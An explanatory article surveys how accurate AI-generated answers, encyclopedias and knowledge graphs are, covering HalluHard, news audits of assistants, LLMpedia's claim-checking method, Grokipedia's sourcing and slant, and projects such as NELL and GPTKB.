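Harder questions produce far more errors. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) started conversations from 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Systems had to cite a source for each factual claim, and the full text of the cited sources, including PDFs, was then fetched to check whether it supported the claim. The best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated about 30% of the time. The conversations ran over several turns, so early mistakes could spread.

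Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.5 several times, so the same test would probably give a lower figure now. But long searches were still difficult in October 2026, when the highest answer precision in *LongSearchEval* was 68%, from GPT-6.1 Sol. On the more ordinary news questions that Wilde and colleagues asked, fewer than 5% of the claims from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were false. How far an assistant can be trusted depends at least as much on the difficulty of the question as on the choice of model.

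### Audits of live assistants

Benchmarks usually test models under controlled conditions, while audits test the products people use, including any search and checking the company has built in. One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

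They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, though not all of those answers were false. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers; for example, a link didn't support the text or was missing. Significant inaccuracies affected 20% and missing context 14%. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the others, and nearly all of the difference came from its sourcing.

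Radio France, one of the broadcasters taking part, asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini presented a joke from a satirical Radio France programme as fact, misquoted it, and linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information.

Results also varied widely with the type of question. The journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war and 47% of those about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of those about how many countries were hosting the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

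The audit's questions included an instruction to use the broadcaster's material where possible, which people don't normally add, and the broadcasters have an interest in how assistants treat their work. The assistants have also changed a good deal since the audit. In the BBC's own sample, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one.

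Later audits are smaller, and their results are mixed. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of those questions by hand. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and that none repeated the main falsehoods around the more sensitive political questions. But some models presented outdated information as current, and several gave a single answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Leaving out these differences is the same kind of omission as a honey page that doesn't mention puppies. The audit also found a few clear inconsistencies.

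In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested AI tools and search engines with 30 questions about false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran. One was based on the false claim that Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that six chatbots handled the questions better than four search engines did. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the AI summaries above search results fared worse. In the same week, though, Full Fact (2026) described several models repeating false claims about faked images, wars and the royal family, both before and after it had published corrections.

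The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), a machine-written digest of news coverage, also lists a wide range of error rates, from 5.1% to almost 40%, for questions about the US midterm elections in November. One study in the digest found an error rate of 5.1% across all its voter questions and 13.9% on questions about how to vote. If the digest is right, the assistants did worse on the questions where a mistake could make someone lose their vote.

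### For and against answering afresh

Even a vet who had written an excellent page about honey would still want to know about the animal's diabetes and surgery. A freshly generated answer can take both into account, along with a warning that a manufacturer issued this morning. This approach also requires work only for questions people ask, whereas the builder of a store has to guess what they will ask.

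Fresh answers also improve whenever the model does. According to Google DeepMind (2025), Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the FACTS search test. An assistant that switched models would have benefited from its next answer onward, while a store written with the older model would keep its mistakes until somebody rechecked or rebuilt it.

But a model doesn't always answer the question it was asked. In 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that Kelly and colleagues had changed. A model that makes this mistake on the question about the diabetic dog gives the standard advice about honey, the same answer a store would return if it matched the question to the wrong entry.

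The main argument against fresh generation is that nobody sees the answer before the user does. If 10,000 people ask about honey, the operator of a knowledge store can pay an expert to review one page for all of them. A system that generates answers afresh has to check 10,000 answers, which would cost $1,700 at 17 cents each, or skip the check. No expert could read them all in time, and the person who receives a wrong answer may be the only one who ever sees it.

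It is less clear that fresh generation misleads more people. If a stored page and a fresh answer each have a 2% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong answers is 200 either way. The stored page is either right for all 10,000 owners or wrong for all of them. A weak model answering afresh spreads its errors out, misleading a different group of roughly 200 people each time. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors, however, mostly recur on the same questions. If the honey question is one of them, nearly all 10,000 owners will get bad advice, as they would from a bad page, but editors will have no page to find and correct.

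## Encyclopedias written by language models

Unlike a fresh answer, an encyclopedia article is a fixed page that editors can revise and researchers can compare with Wikipedia. By 2024 language models could write passable articles, but only in modest numbers and from documents retrieved for the purpose. STORM, from Stanford, simulated interviews in which a model used web pages to answer questions, then outlined and wrote the article. It produced hundreds of articles. WikiCrow, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, wrote about human genes from research papers, and its developers reported that its articles were more accurate on average than Wikipedia's.

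Two far larger projects followed. Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, is a public website with millions of articles, but xAI has not disclosed how it produces them. LLMpedia is a research project with about 1.3 million articles. Its makers have published the prompts, the articles and the verdicts of their audit, which makes it much easier to see how such a store is built.

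### Building LLMpedia

The models behind LLMpedia write entirely from the knowledge stored in their parameters. Saeed and Razniewski wanted to examine that knowledge without anyone choosing the questions, and it would have been impossible to separate from retrieved text.

The process starts with a single entry on Vannevar Bush, who designed the Memex. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini proposes six or seven section headings suited to the subject, writes the article under them, and marks names in the text as links. Links that pass filtering join a queue. The model then writes an article for each linked subject, and those articles supply more links.

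Each article contains about 70 links, most of them to subjects that other articles have already mentioned. A program first standardises capitals, punctuation and the like, so that "U.S." and "US" count as one subject. The model then rejects terms too general for an article, such as "engineer". Finally, a program compares the vectors of the remaining terms with those of existing subjects. If a pair has a cosine similarity above 0.90 (1 means that the vectors point the same way), the model reads about 30 words on each and decides whether both terms refer to the same subject. It merges Deutschland with Germany but keeps Apple the company separate from the fruit. Of 70 million links in gpt-5-mini's articles, about 1.06 million added a new subject to the queue.

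That model wrote about a million articles. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 wrote 120,000 each, and smaller runs on set topics make up the rest. The project cost about $3,500 in OpenAI fees, not counting the hardware for the other two models. Although all three models started from the entry on Bush, only 7.3% of the subjects in their first 120,000 articles appear in all three collections.

None of these filters checks whether an article is true, or even whether its subject exists. They can also exclude real people, because the first filter treats a second person with exactly the same name as a repeat of the first. LLMpedia's *Bill Adair* describes the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, whom the model reached through its article on PolitiFact. A baseball player also linked simply as "Bill Adair" would not have got a page.

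Saeed and Razniewski tested an extra step at build time, in which the model wrote a fact sheet before each article. In a trial on 500 articles, this cut false claims by about a fifth but raised the cost by a third, so they left it out. Letting the model reason for longer nearly doubled the false claims, apparently because the model added speculative detail.

### Supported, refuted or insufficient

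The checking came afterwards, on a sample. A smaller model, gpt-4.1-nano, extracted up to ten single-fact claims from an article. A program then fetched evidence using only the subject's name. In one version of the test the evidence was the subject's Wikipedia article, and in the other it was up to three web pages, mainly from a list of 133 reference works, official sites, journals and news organisations. Searching for the claims themselves might have favoured pages that happened to agree with the article, but searching by name finds no support for a true claim documented only on a page about something else.

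The smaller model gives each claim one of three labels. A claim is *supported* if the evidence states or directly implies it, and *refuted* if the evidence contradicts it, for instance if the article says a school was founded in 1920 and the evidence says 1850. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, or doesn't address it at all, the claim is *insufficient*, or unverifiable.

Let *n*ₛ, *n*ᵣ and *n*ᵤ be the numbers of supported, refuted and unverifiable claims, and *N* their total. The audit uses two main measures:

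precision = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ᵣ)

true rate = *n*ₛ / *N*

Precision ignores unverifiable claims, so it can be much higher than the true rate. Saeed and Razniewski give the example of an article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Wikipedia supported four of the article's ten claims and refuted none, so the precision was 100% and the true rate 40%. The listed websites supported five of the other six claims.

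The table gives results for gpt-5-mini's articles. Saeed and Razniewski calculated the rates for each article and then averaged them.

| Sample | Evidence | Subjects with usable evidence | Supported (true rate) | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link from the first entry | Wikipedia | 10 of 10 | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Three links away | Wikipedia | 168 of 200 | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
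| Six links away | Wikipedia | 102 of 200 | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random articles | Wikipedia | 567 of 1,000 | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| Random articles on subjects absent from Wikipedia | Listed websites | 311 of 433 | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

Precision on the random articles was 97.1% against Wikipedia. Nearly all of gpt-5-mini's articles are at least four links from Bush, so most subjects in the random sample are fairly obscure.

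### What an unverifiable claim shows

An unverifiable claim may be true or false. On the subjects that Wikipedia covers, the real share of false claims could therefore be anywhere from 1.2%, if every unverifiable claim is true, to 31.7%, if every one is false. (This takes the other labels as correct.)

In their main paper, Saeed and Razniewski lean towards the lower end. They argue that the model doesn't produce more falsehoods on obscure subjects, and that outside evidence doesn't cover the model's knowledge. The shorter paper that accompanies their website is more cautious and allows that an unverifiable claim may be "plausible hallucination".

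The caution seems right. If a model invents a minor official's birthplace, there will rarely be a page that contradicts it, so the claim will be counted as unverifiable. A low refuted rate is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't inventing things. Missing Wikipedia articles also can't directly explain why unverifiable claims rise from 4% to 43% with distance from Bush, because those rates cover only subjects that have an article. Wikipedia's articles on obscure subjects may be shorter and confirm or refute fewer claims, or the model may invent more, but the audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

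For a similar reason, the 68.4% true rate is hard to compare with gpt-5-mini's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which leading models score over 90%. Saeed and Razniewski stress that the true rate is more than 21 points lower. But every MMLU question has a recorded answer, so none of the model's answers can be counted as unverifiable. Of the gpt-5-mini claims that the evidence confirmed or refuted, more than 90% were true.

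The labels also depend on the model that assigned them. One reviewer checked 99 of its verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 for each label, and agreed with 87.9% of them. For 30 verdicts based on other websites, agreement was 84.4%. Agreement was lowest for refuted claims in both sets.

This sample is too small to confirm a false rate as low as 1.2%. Because 68.4% of claims are supported, each of the 33 supported claims in the sample represents about 2% of all claims. If the reviewer had found just one of them to be false, the estimated false rate would rise to about 3%. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent. Agreement of 81.8% on refuted claims means the reviewer confirmed 27 of the 33, but the reviewer's total of refuted claims is 24.

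The public audit covers 2,010 subjects, or about one in 650 articles, so a page opened at random is almost certainly unaudited. The site warns that its articles may be inaccurate, and some are visibly broken. DeepSeek's article on ancient Babylon, for example, gets stuck repeating itself.

### Grokipedia's method and its label

Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles, about an eighth as many as English Wikipedia. By August 2026 it had over six million (DiResta and Robertson, 2026, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*). Most of what outsiders know about its method comes from Musk. *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025) quotes him as saying on a podcast that his team had Grok, xAI's language model, go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". Grok was to research the rest of the internet, fix mistakes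 and add context.

According to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), Grok also assembles the citations. Saeed and Razniewski found traces of Grok's exchanges with software tools in the text of a published article, which suggests that it looks things up while writing. If so, Grokipedia is closer to a compiled wiki than to LLMpedia.

Many of the articles carry the words "Fact-checked by Grok". A reader can't tell from this which claims Grok checked, what evidence it used or how many claims it rejected. If it compared each claim with the cited page, it could still have accepted false claims from a bad source. If it relied on memory, it may have approved its own mistakes, as the models in the medical-image experiment did 71% of the time.

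Readers can't edit an article, but they can suggest corrections, which the same model, Grok, accepts or rejects. Grok also submits its own suggestions. An analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, reported in CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), found that Grok had come to make more than three quarters of the suggestions. It accepted two thirds of its own and 70% of those from people. In the first few months, the median decision took about three minutes.

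Grok doesn't approve everything it proposes. But an acceptance rate doesn't show whether it rejects the right suggestions, and some of its rejections have little to do with truth. It proposed adding to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's entry that she had refused an interview with a Fox News host, then rejected the suggestion because the quarrel was too minor. The day after the US government released a batch of files on Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him, although the new batch mentioned him several times.

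Outside evidence can change Grok's decisions about Grokipedia entries. In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* (Savage, 2026), a *New York Times* reporter describes an entry that got the basic details of his life right but added false claims. His follow-up, *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026), reports that Grok agreed to delete one of the false claims, citing a Justice Department press release and his own blog post. Such appeals were impossible for about five months of 2026, while Grokipedia was not processing suggestions.

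### Copying and citing

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) carried out the widest audit in *What did Elon change?*. They downloaded 883,858 articles, 99.8% of the site, in the three days after the launch and compared them with a copy of English Wikipedia from the same week. They cut each article into overlapping passages, turned the passages into vectors and measured how similar the two versions were.

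Much of Grokipedia is Wikipedia with small changes. Fifty-six percent of the articles carry a notice that they adapt Wikipedia's text, and these had an average similarity of 0.90 to the originals. The others averaged 0.77, but some also contained copied passages. For example, an article on an Indian power station has no notice but reproduces Wikipedia's mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

Triedman, who also works part-time for the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial arm, and Mantzarlis then compared the sources the two encyclopedias cite. Wikipedia's editors have rated the reliability of about 880 frequently discussed websites. Sites they consider generally reliable received 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's. Sites they consider generally unreliable received 2.9% of Wikipedia's and 5.4% of Grokipedia's. Blacklisted sites were cited in 0.6% of Wikipedia's articles and 5.5%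 of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, and Wikipedia never cited it.

Musk created Grokipedia because he distrusts Wikipedia's editors, so their list is hardly a neutral standard. But a separate set of scores, which combines several outside ratings of news sites, gave a similar result. Neither the list nor the scores cover most of the sites that the two encyclopedias cite, and a poor source can still be right about a particular fact.

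Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links in Grokipedia to Grok conversations that users had shared. In one, a user asked for dirt on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. Grok provided some, adding that part of it was speculative, and Grokipedia's article on Verhofstadt cites the conversation as a source. The claim would pass a check against its citation, even though the source is only an earlier answer from the same chatbot.

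The two main audits measured citations differently, and their results seem to conflict. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia had almost twice as many citations as Wikipedia in total. Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, found fewer references per thousand words in Grokipedia (20.8) than in Wikipedia (35.0).

The two audits differ partly because one counted citations and the other divided them by length, and Grokipedia's articles are longer. But the choice of articles probably matters more. Yasseri and Mohammadi started from Wikipedia's 20,000 most-edited pages and kept the 17,790 that had at least 500 words in both encyclopedias. On those pages Grokipedia averaged 7,662 words and Wikipedia 6,281. Multiplying average length by average citation density gives very roughly 160 references per article for Grokipedia and 220 for Wikipedia, so Grokipedia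 seems to have had fewer even in total. Wikipedia's most-edited pages have gained many references through years of argument. On an ordinary subject, where Wikipedia may have a few paragraphs and a few sources, a long machine-written article can easily cite more.

The choice of pages also affects how original Grokipedia looks. A later version of the study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in May 2026, estimated that Grokipedia had extensively rewritten 66% of the pages, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026). Across the whole site, only 44% of articles lacked the Wikipedia notice, compared with 93% of those on controversial topics. The Signpost (2026), the Wikipedia community's newspaper, describes another study that used only the 100 most-revised articles. Audits of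 such pages cover the articles that are most independent of Wikipedia and probably the most contentious.

### Slant

Yasseri and Mohammadi measured political slant by giving each cited news outlet a published score from −1 (left) to 1 (right) and averaging the scores for each article, counting an outlet once for every mention. Grokipedia's sources tended to be further to the right than Wikipedia's in articles that differed a lot from the Wikipedia version, but the average hardly changed in articles that stayed close to it. In the PNAS version of the paper, the rightward shift was consistent in articles on religion, history, and literature and art.

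The rewritten articles still drew mostly on left-leaning outlets, so Musk could describe the shift as the correction he had promised. The measure can't settle whether it was one, because an outlet's politics don't determine whether a given report is accurate, and the scores reflect American politics. It also doesn't cover the articles' wording. Triedman and Mantzarlis noticed that the entries on the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, and the congresswoman Pramila Jayapal gave more prominence to controversies than Wikipedia did, but they describe this as anecdotal.

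Checking an article claim by claim can miss slant entirely. In an experiment with LLMpedia, Saeed and Razniewski had models write about the same subjects from left-leaning, conservative and scientifically neutral viewpoints. In articles on Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning versions used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" about 5.6 more times per thousand words than the conservative ones, which used more of the language of development. Yet for the same model and topic, precision differed by at most 3.6 points across the three viewpoints, so the articles were about equally accurate even though they selected and framed facts differently.

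### How accurate is Grokipedia?

Saeed and Razniewski tested whether Grokipedia's claims are true, which the audits of copying, sources and slant didn't do. They took 1,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia subjects, had gpt-5-mini write an article on each from memory, and downloaded Grokipedia's versions in February 2026. They then ran their audit on up to ten claims from each article.

| | LLMpedia | Grokipedia |
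|---|---|---|
| Supported by Wikipedia | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| Refuted by Wikipedia | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| Unverifiable from Wikipedia | 13.3% | 19.1% |
| Supported by listed websites | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| Refuted by listed websites | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Unverifiable from listed websites | 23.0% | 24.9% |
| Average length in words | 2,016 | 7,376 |

Surprisingly, a small model working from memory did better than Grokipedia, which apparently looks things up. Saeed and Razniewski suspect that Grokipedia confuses people and passages when it combines its sources. They found one article that mixed up a politician with a basketball player and another that blended three people into one.

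The difference in article length weakens this comparison, though. Ten claims cover much less of a 7,000-word article than of a 2,000-word one, and a longer article has more room for true details that Wikipedia leaves out, which the audit would label unverifiable. If the ten claims are typical and the number of claims grows in proportion to article length, an average Grokipedia article contains more than three times as many supported claims as its LLMpedia counterpart and about eight times as many refuted ones. Which encyclopedia is better could therefore depend on whether a reader cares more about detail or about avoiding errors.

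The subject of a biography can recognise false claims that no published source contradicts. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026), PolitiFact's founder checked his own 5,600-word Grokipedia entry and found 32 errors. Grok seemed to have invented only seven of them outright, including an award from Manhattan College. Wikipedia's entry on him has 700 words and no errors.

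Grokipedia has another entry under Adair's name, which says he spent 19 years in minor league baseball and briefly managed the Chicago White Sox before becoming a journalist and winning a Pulitzer Prize. It merges him with Marion Danne "Bill" Adair, who worked in baseball and died in 2002. Both entries carry the fact-checking label. Adair found too many errors in the merged entry to count. Grok could have found reliable sources for many of the baseball claims and for the journalism, so every claim might well have passed a check against its citation.

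Adair's count is hard to reconcile with a false rate of 1.8%. At that rate, 32 errors would require nearly 1,800 claims, or one for every three words of the article. Adair may have counted faults that an audit wouldn't treat as false claims. An audit would probably have labelled some of the 32 unverifiable, since few pages mention an award that somebody didn't win. One entry can also be much worse than average, and this one is about a far less famous subject than the 1,000 in the comparison, so Grok has less published material to draw on.

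People who check Grokipedia for errors also make mistakes. Tuquero, writing for PolitiFact, found that the entry on the singer Feist cited a 2017 music ranking for her father's death in 2021. Tuquero also wrote that Grokipedia had a detail of the Nobel ceremony wrong, but PolitiFact later withdrew that claim because Grokipedia was right.

### What Wikipedia can lack

Despite Grokipedia's many errors, Adair thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from it. Grok is good at finding details on obscure websites, and its articles can supply context and balance that Wikipedia's lack. Wikipedia's entry on Adair is accurate, but it dwells on trivial events, underplays larger ones and contains no criticism of his work.

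DiResta and Robertson, who also criticize Grokipedia, consider many of its articles thorough and well structured. Wikipedia's section on the career of the Canadian actress Ellen David was a single long sentence listing her films, while Grokipedia offered a readable summary and a table of her roles. Machine-written encyclopedias can also cover subjects that volunteers haven't. About 43% of the subjects in LLMpedia's random sample have no Wikipedia article, although some of LLMpedia's subjects may not exist.

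The extra detail makes Grokipedia harder to read. Yasseri and Mohammadi estimated that its articles require three to four more years of schooling than Wikipedia's. The entry on Adair explains PolitiFact's rating scale eight times.

Wikipedia's best articles contain mistakes too. For a month from 5 October 2025, Bayer asked ChatGPT each day to find an error in the article featured on Wikipedia's front page (*AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, 2025). In 28 of the 31 articles, it found at least one error that he considered valid, and he had corrected 35 errors by the time he published the results. An audit that uses Wikipedia as its evidence would therefore count some errors copied from Wikipedia as supported and some corrections of Wikipedia's errors as refuted.

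## Knowledge graphs built by machines

Anyone auditing an encyclopedia article must first split it into single claims, as Saeed and Razniewski did with LLMpedia. A knowledge graph already stores each claim separately, as a triple. Because every triple has the same three parts, a program can compare millions of them and reject some of the false ones without parsing any prose.

### Where the triples come from

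To turn "WLS-TV broadcasts from Chicago" into a triple, a program finds the two names, decides what kind of thing each one is, and picks a relation that matches the words between them. The result might be (WLS-TV, tvStationInCity, Chicago). The program must also decide which entry each name belongs to. "Munich" can mean the city or Steven Spielberg's film, and "The Big Apple" should lead to the entry on New York. A program that confuses the two Munichs attaches facts about the film to the city, and one that misses a synonym ends up with two entries for the same thing.

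A program can also extract triples from a language model without any documents. It asks the model about one subject and then about each name in the answers, much as LLMpedia grew by following its own links. Razniewski and other researchers had already used this method to build a graph called GPTKB.

### Rules that can reject a triple

Suppose a graph has a relation called currentRepresentative. A type rule requires the relation's subject to be a congressional district and its object to be a person. A one-value rule allows each district only one current representative. The graph also has a rule that nothing can be both a city and a person.

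A program misreads a page and proposes the triple (Ohio's 7th congressional district, currentRepresentative, Canton). A representative must be a person, and the graph already lists Canton as a city, so the program rejects the triple without using any information about Ohio's politics.

Now suppose it proposes William McKinley instead. He is a person, so the triple satisfies every rule if the graph has no other representative for the district. But it is false, because McKinley represented a different Ohio district and died in 1901. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, found this triple in a version of GPTKB. Adding a rule that current office-holders must be alive would exclude McKinley, but not a living politician from a neighbouring district. If the right name is proposed later, the one-value rule exposes a conflict but doesn't show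 which triple is wrong, and a program that always keeps the earlier triple would reject the correct one.

Agreement between extractors is another check. If one program reads sentences and another reads tables, a triple that both produce is more likely to be true. This helps much less when the two programs make the same mistakes.

### How NELL's categories drifted

The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started in January 2010, used nearly all of these checks. Its makers gave it 123 categories and 55 relations, with 10 to 15 examples of each. NELL searched 500 million web pages for phrases that often surrounded known examples, such as "mayor of X", and used those phrases to find new ones. Other components searched lists and tables, learned from spelling (art movements often end in "ism"), and used rules to derive new triples from existing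 ones. Each round started from the enlarged graph, so NELL was training on its own earlier extractions.

A triple entered the graph if one component gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several components proposed it with less confidence. For the phrase-reading component, the probability was 1 − 0.5*ᶜ*, where *c* is the number of phrases that produced the triple. Three phrases give 0.875 and four give about 0.94, so four were enough to pass the threshold. The formula is a rule of thumb that amounts to assuming each phrase is wrong half the time, independently of the others.

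After 67 days, NELL had accepted 242,453 statements, 95% of which only placed something in a category. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, had people judge 100 statements from each third of the run. Precision was 90% in the first third, 71% in the second and 57% in the last, or 74% overall. With samples of 100, the margin of error on the lowest figure is roughly ten points, much smaller than the decline. The judges also accepted facts that had once been true, such as a team's former coach, so the share of statements still true at the time was lower than these figures.

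Carlson and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. NELL found the easiest facts first, and its early mistakes led it to make more. For example, NELL correctly listed "cookies" as a baked good. But cookies are also small files that websites store in a browser, so NELL learned "X are enabled in" as a phrase typical of baked goods and used it to find "persistent cookies". The spelling component also classified "persistent cookies" as a baked good, because it ended in "cookies". NELL's design relied on its components making different mistakes, but here both had learned from the same entry.

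Some categories drifted far more than others. In samples of 25, precision in the card games category fell from 40% to 20% and then to zero, while the number of entries NELL accepted per period rose from 584 to 2,472. Gambling spam probably caused the decline, through entries such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". Precision for statements about which team an athlete played for stayed at 100% throughout.

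The 2010 version of NELL could never withdraw a statement, but later versions could. *Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) reports that NELL's reading became more accurate between 2010 and 2016, on a test of 31 categories and relations. By July 2017 it held about 117 million candidate statements, only 3.8 million of them with high confidence. Errors could still spread. For example, NELL came to treat phrases ending in "layer" as sports positions, so it classified "cloud layer" as one.

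Mutual exclusion also helped only when NELL had a competing category for the wrong entries. Fewer than half the entries in its "machine learning author" category were correct, partly because NELL added other computer scientists. A category for researchers in human-computer interaction, for example, could have kept some of them out, but NELL had none. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that statements can be consistent and still be wrong, which is a general weakness of consistency checks.

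### A probability for every triple

NELL's threshold turned a degree of confidence into a yes or no. Google's *Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) instead kept a probability for each triple, so that each user of the graph could choose a threshold. It combined triples extracted from the web with the contents of existing graphs. If an extractor extracted the claim that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, the system could lower the claim's probability because an existing graph recorded that he had been US president. The extractor might have confused him with his father or taken this from a spam page.

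Extractors give triples scores, but a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of being true, and different extractors use different scales. The researchers therefore calibrated the scores, so that about 90% of the triples given a probability of 0.9 would be true. They did this by comparing extracted triples with Freebase, a large curated graph that Google owned. They counted a triple as true if it appeared in Freebase, and as false if Freebase had a different value for the same subject and relation instead. If Freebase had no value, they left the triple out. They then fitted a curve that converted each score into the share of triples with that score that counted as true. For example, if 700 of 1,000 triples with a score of 0.9 matched Freebase, the curve would convert that score to about 0.7.

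This method calibrated the graph to Freebase, which was incomplete. If Freebase listed two of a person's three children, a correct triple about the third counted as false. The probabilities could therefore be too low for relations with several values. Mistakes in Freebase would also have distorted them.

Knowledge Vault contained 1.6 billion triples, of which 271 million had a probability of 0.9 or more. Even if those probabilities were perfectly calibrated, up to 27 million of these triples could be false. *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (Dong, 2014) reports that Google's main Knowledge Graph, which supplies facts for search results, required 99% accuracy. A threshold of 0.9 doesn't guarantee that level of accuracy, and a higher threshold leaves out more true triples.

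### GPTKB and its successors

In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built GPTKB from triples generated by OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, starting with Vannevar Bush, as LLMpedia later did. They collected 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities in 27 hours, for about $3,500. They then had a different model judge 1,000 triples against extracts from web pages. It rated 31% true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false. Plausible triples were consistent with the extracts but not confirmed by them, much like LLMpedia's unverifiable claims. The share of true triples could therefore be anywhere from 31% to 92%, even if the judge made no mistakes.

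The graph also contained many duplicates. The river Elbe had at least five entries, including "River Elbe", "Elbe River" and "The Elbe River". Three gave its length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km. Only 8,000 of the 318,000 triples that named somebody's spouse had a matching triple in the other direction. A program could add the missing ones by rule, but any false marriage would then appear twice.

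A graph extracted from a model also records only one of the many sets of answers the model could have given. When Hu and colleagues asked the model about Bush 100 times, 52 replies contained about 21 triples each, while another 32 averaged 38. How much GPTKB records about a subject therefore depends partly on chance.

Two larger projects followed, using stronger models. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph built from GPT-4.1, and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes one built from GPT-5.1. The accuracy figures in the table come from automatic checks of 1,000 triples per graph.

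| | GPTKB (2024) | GPTKB v1.5 (2025) | GPTKB 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| True | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
| Plausible | 61% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Implausible or false | 8% | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Model fees | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |

The rise from 31% to 92.8% probably overstates the improvement. The judge of the newest graph could run its own web searches and saw a short description of each subject. Without the descriptions, it rated only 80% of the triples true and 7.7% false (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, *GPTKB 2.0*, 2026). The 80% figure is much closer to the 75.5% for v1.5. People who checked 200 triples from the newest graph, using web evidence, rated 94.5% true and 2% false. At that rate, the whole graph would contain roughly 770,000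 false triples.

The main change in GPTKB 2.0 is that it matches names to entries as the graph grows. For each new name, a model receives the triple the name came from and descriptions of the five most similar entries. It then chooses one of them, creates a new entry or abstains. This step reduced the number of entries listed as eurozone members from 365 to 30, which is still more than the actual 21 because the graph confuses some countries with their governments. The step also introduces errors. In a sample of 100 cases where it matched a new name to an existing entry with a different name, nine matches were wrong.

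In *GPTKB Studio*, Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) turned the method into a tool that builds a graph on any topic from any model. In their tests, only 78% of merges were correct. For example, the tool wrongly merged *Sonnengott*, German for "sun god", into the Babylonian god Shamash. A more cautious setting raised the share of correct merges from 73% to 87% but left 1,104 entries for the same topic instead of 662.

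None of these graphs makes much use of the rules that protected NELL. NELL's makers could specify the types for 55 relations by hand, but GPTKB 2.0 has 207,633 relations, most of which nobody defined in advance. In v1.5, Ghosh and colleagues found that the objects of the relation "children" included both people and numbers. A simple type rule would have caught this, but not most of the errors they examined. Of 50 triples they couldn't verify, 32 had the wrong object, usually something closely related to the right one, as with McKinley.

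### Extracting records to answer questions

Language models can also extract triples or similar records from documents, so a checker can compare the records with the source text. Petrov and colleagues tested how well their company's product does this. The product got 90.4% of individual records right, but only 62.7% of its complete outputs had no errors. If errors were independent, these figures would imply four or five records per output (0.904⁴·⁶ ≈ 0.63). A system that needs every record to be right, such as one that counts failed payments, is much less reliable than the accuracy of single records suggests.

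On a separate test of answering questions from stored conversations, the product scored 97.1 out of 100, while its competitors scored 80.2 to 87.2. The two results are compatible because many questions need only one record. But Petrov and colleagues were testing their own product, and conversation logs are a narrow kind of document.

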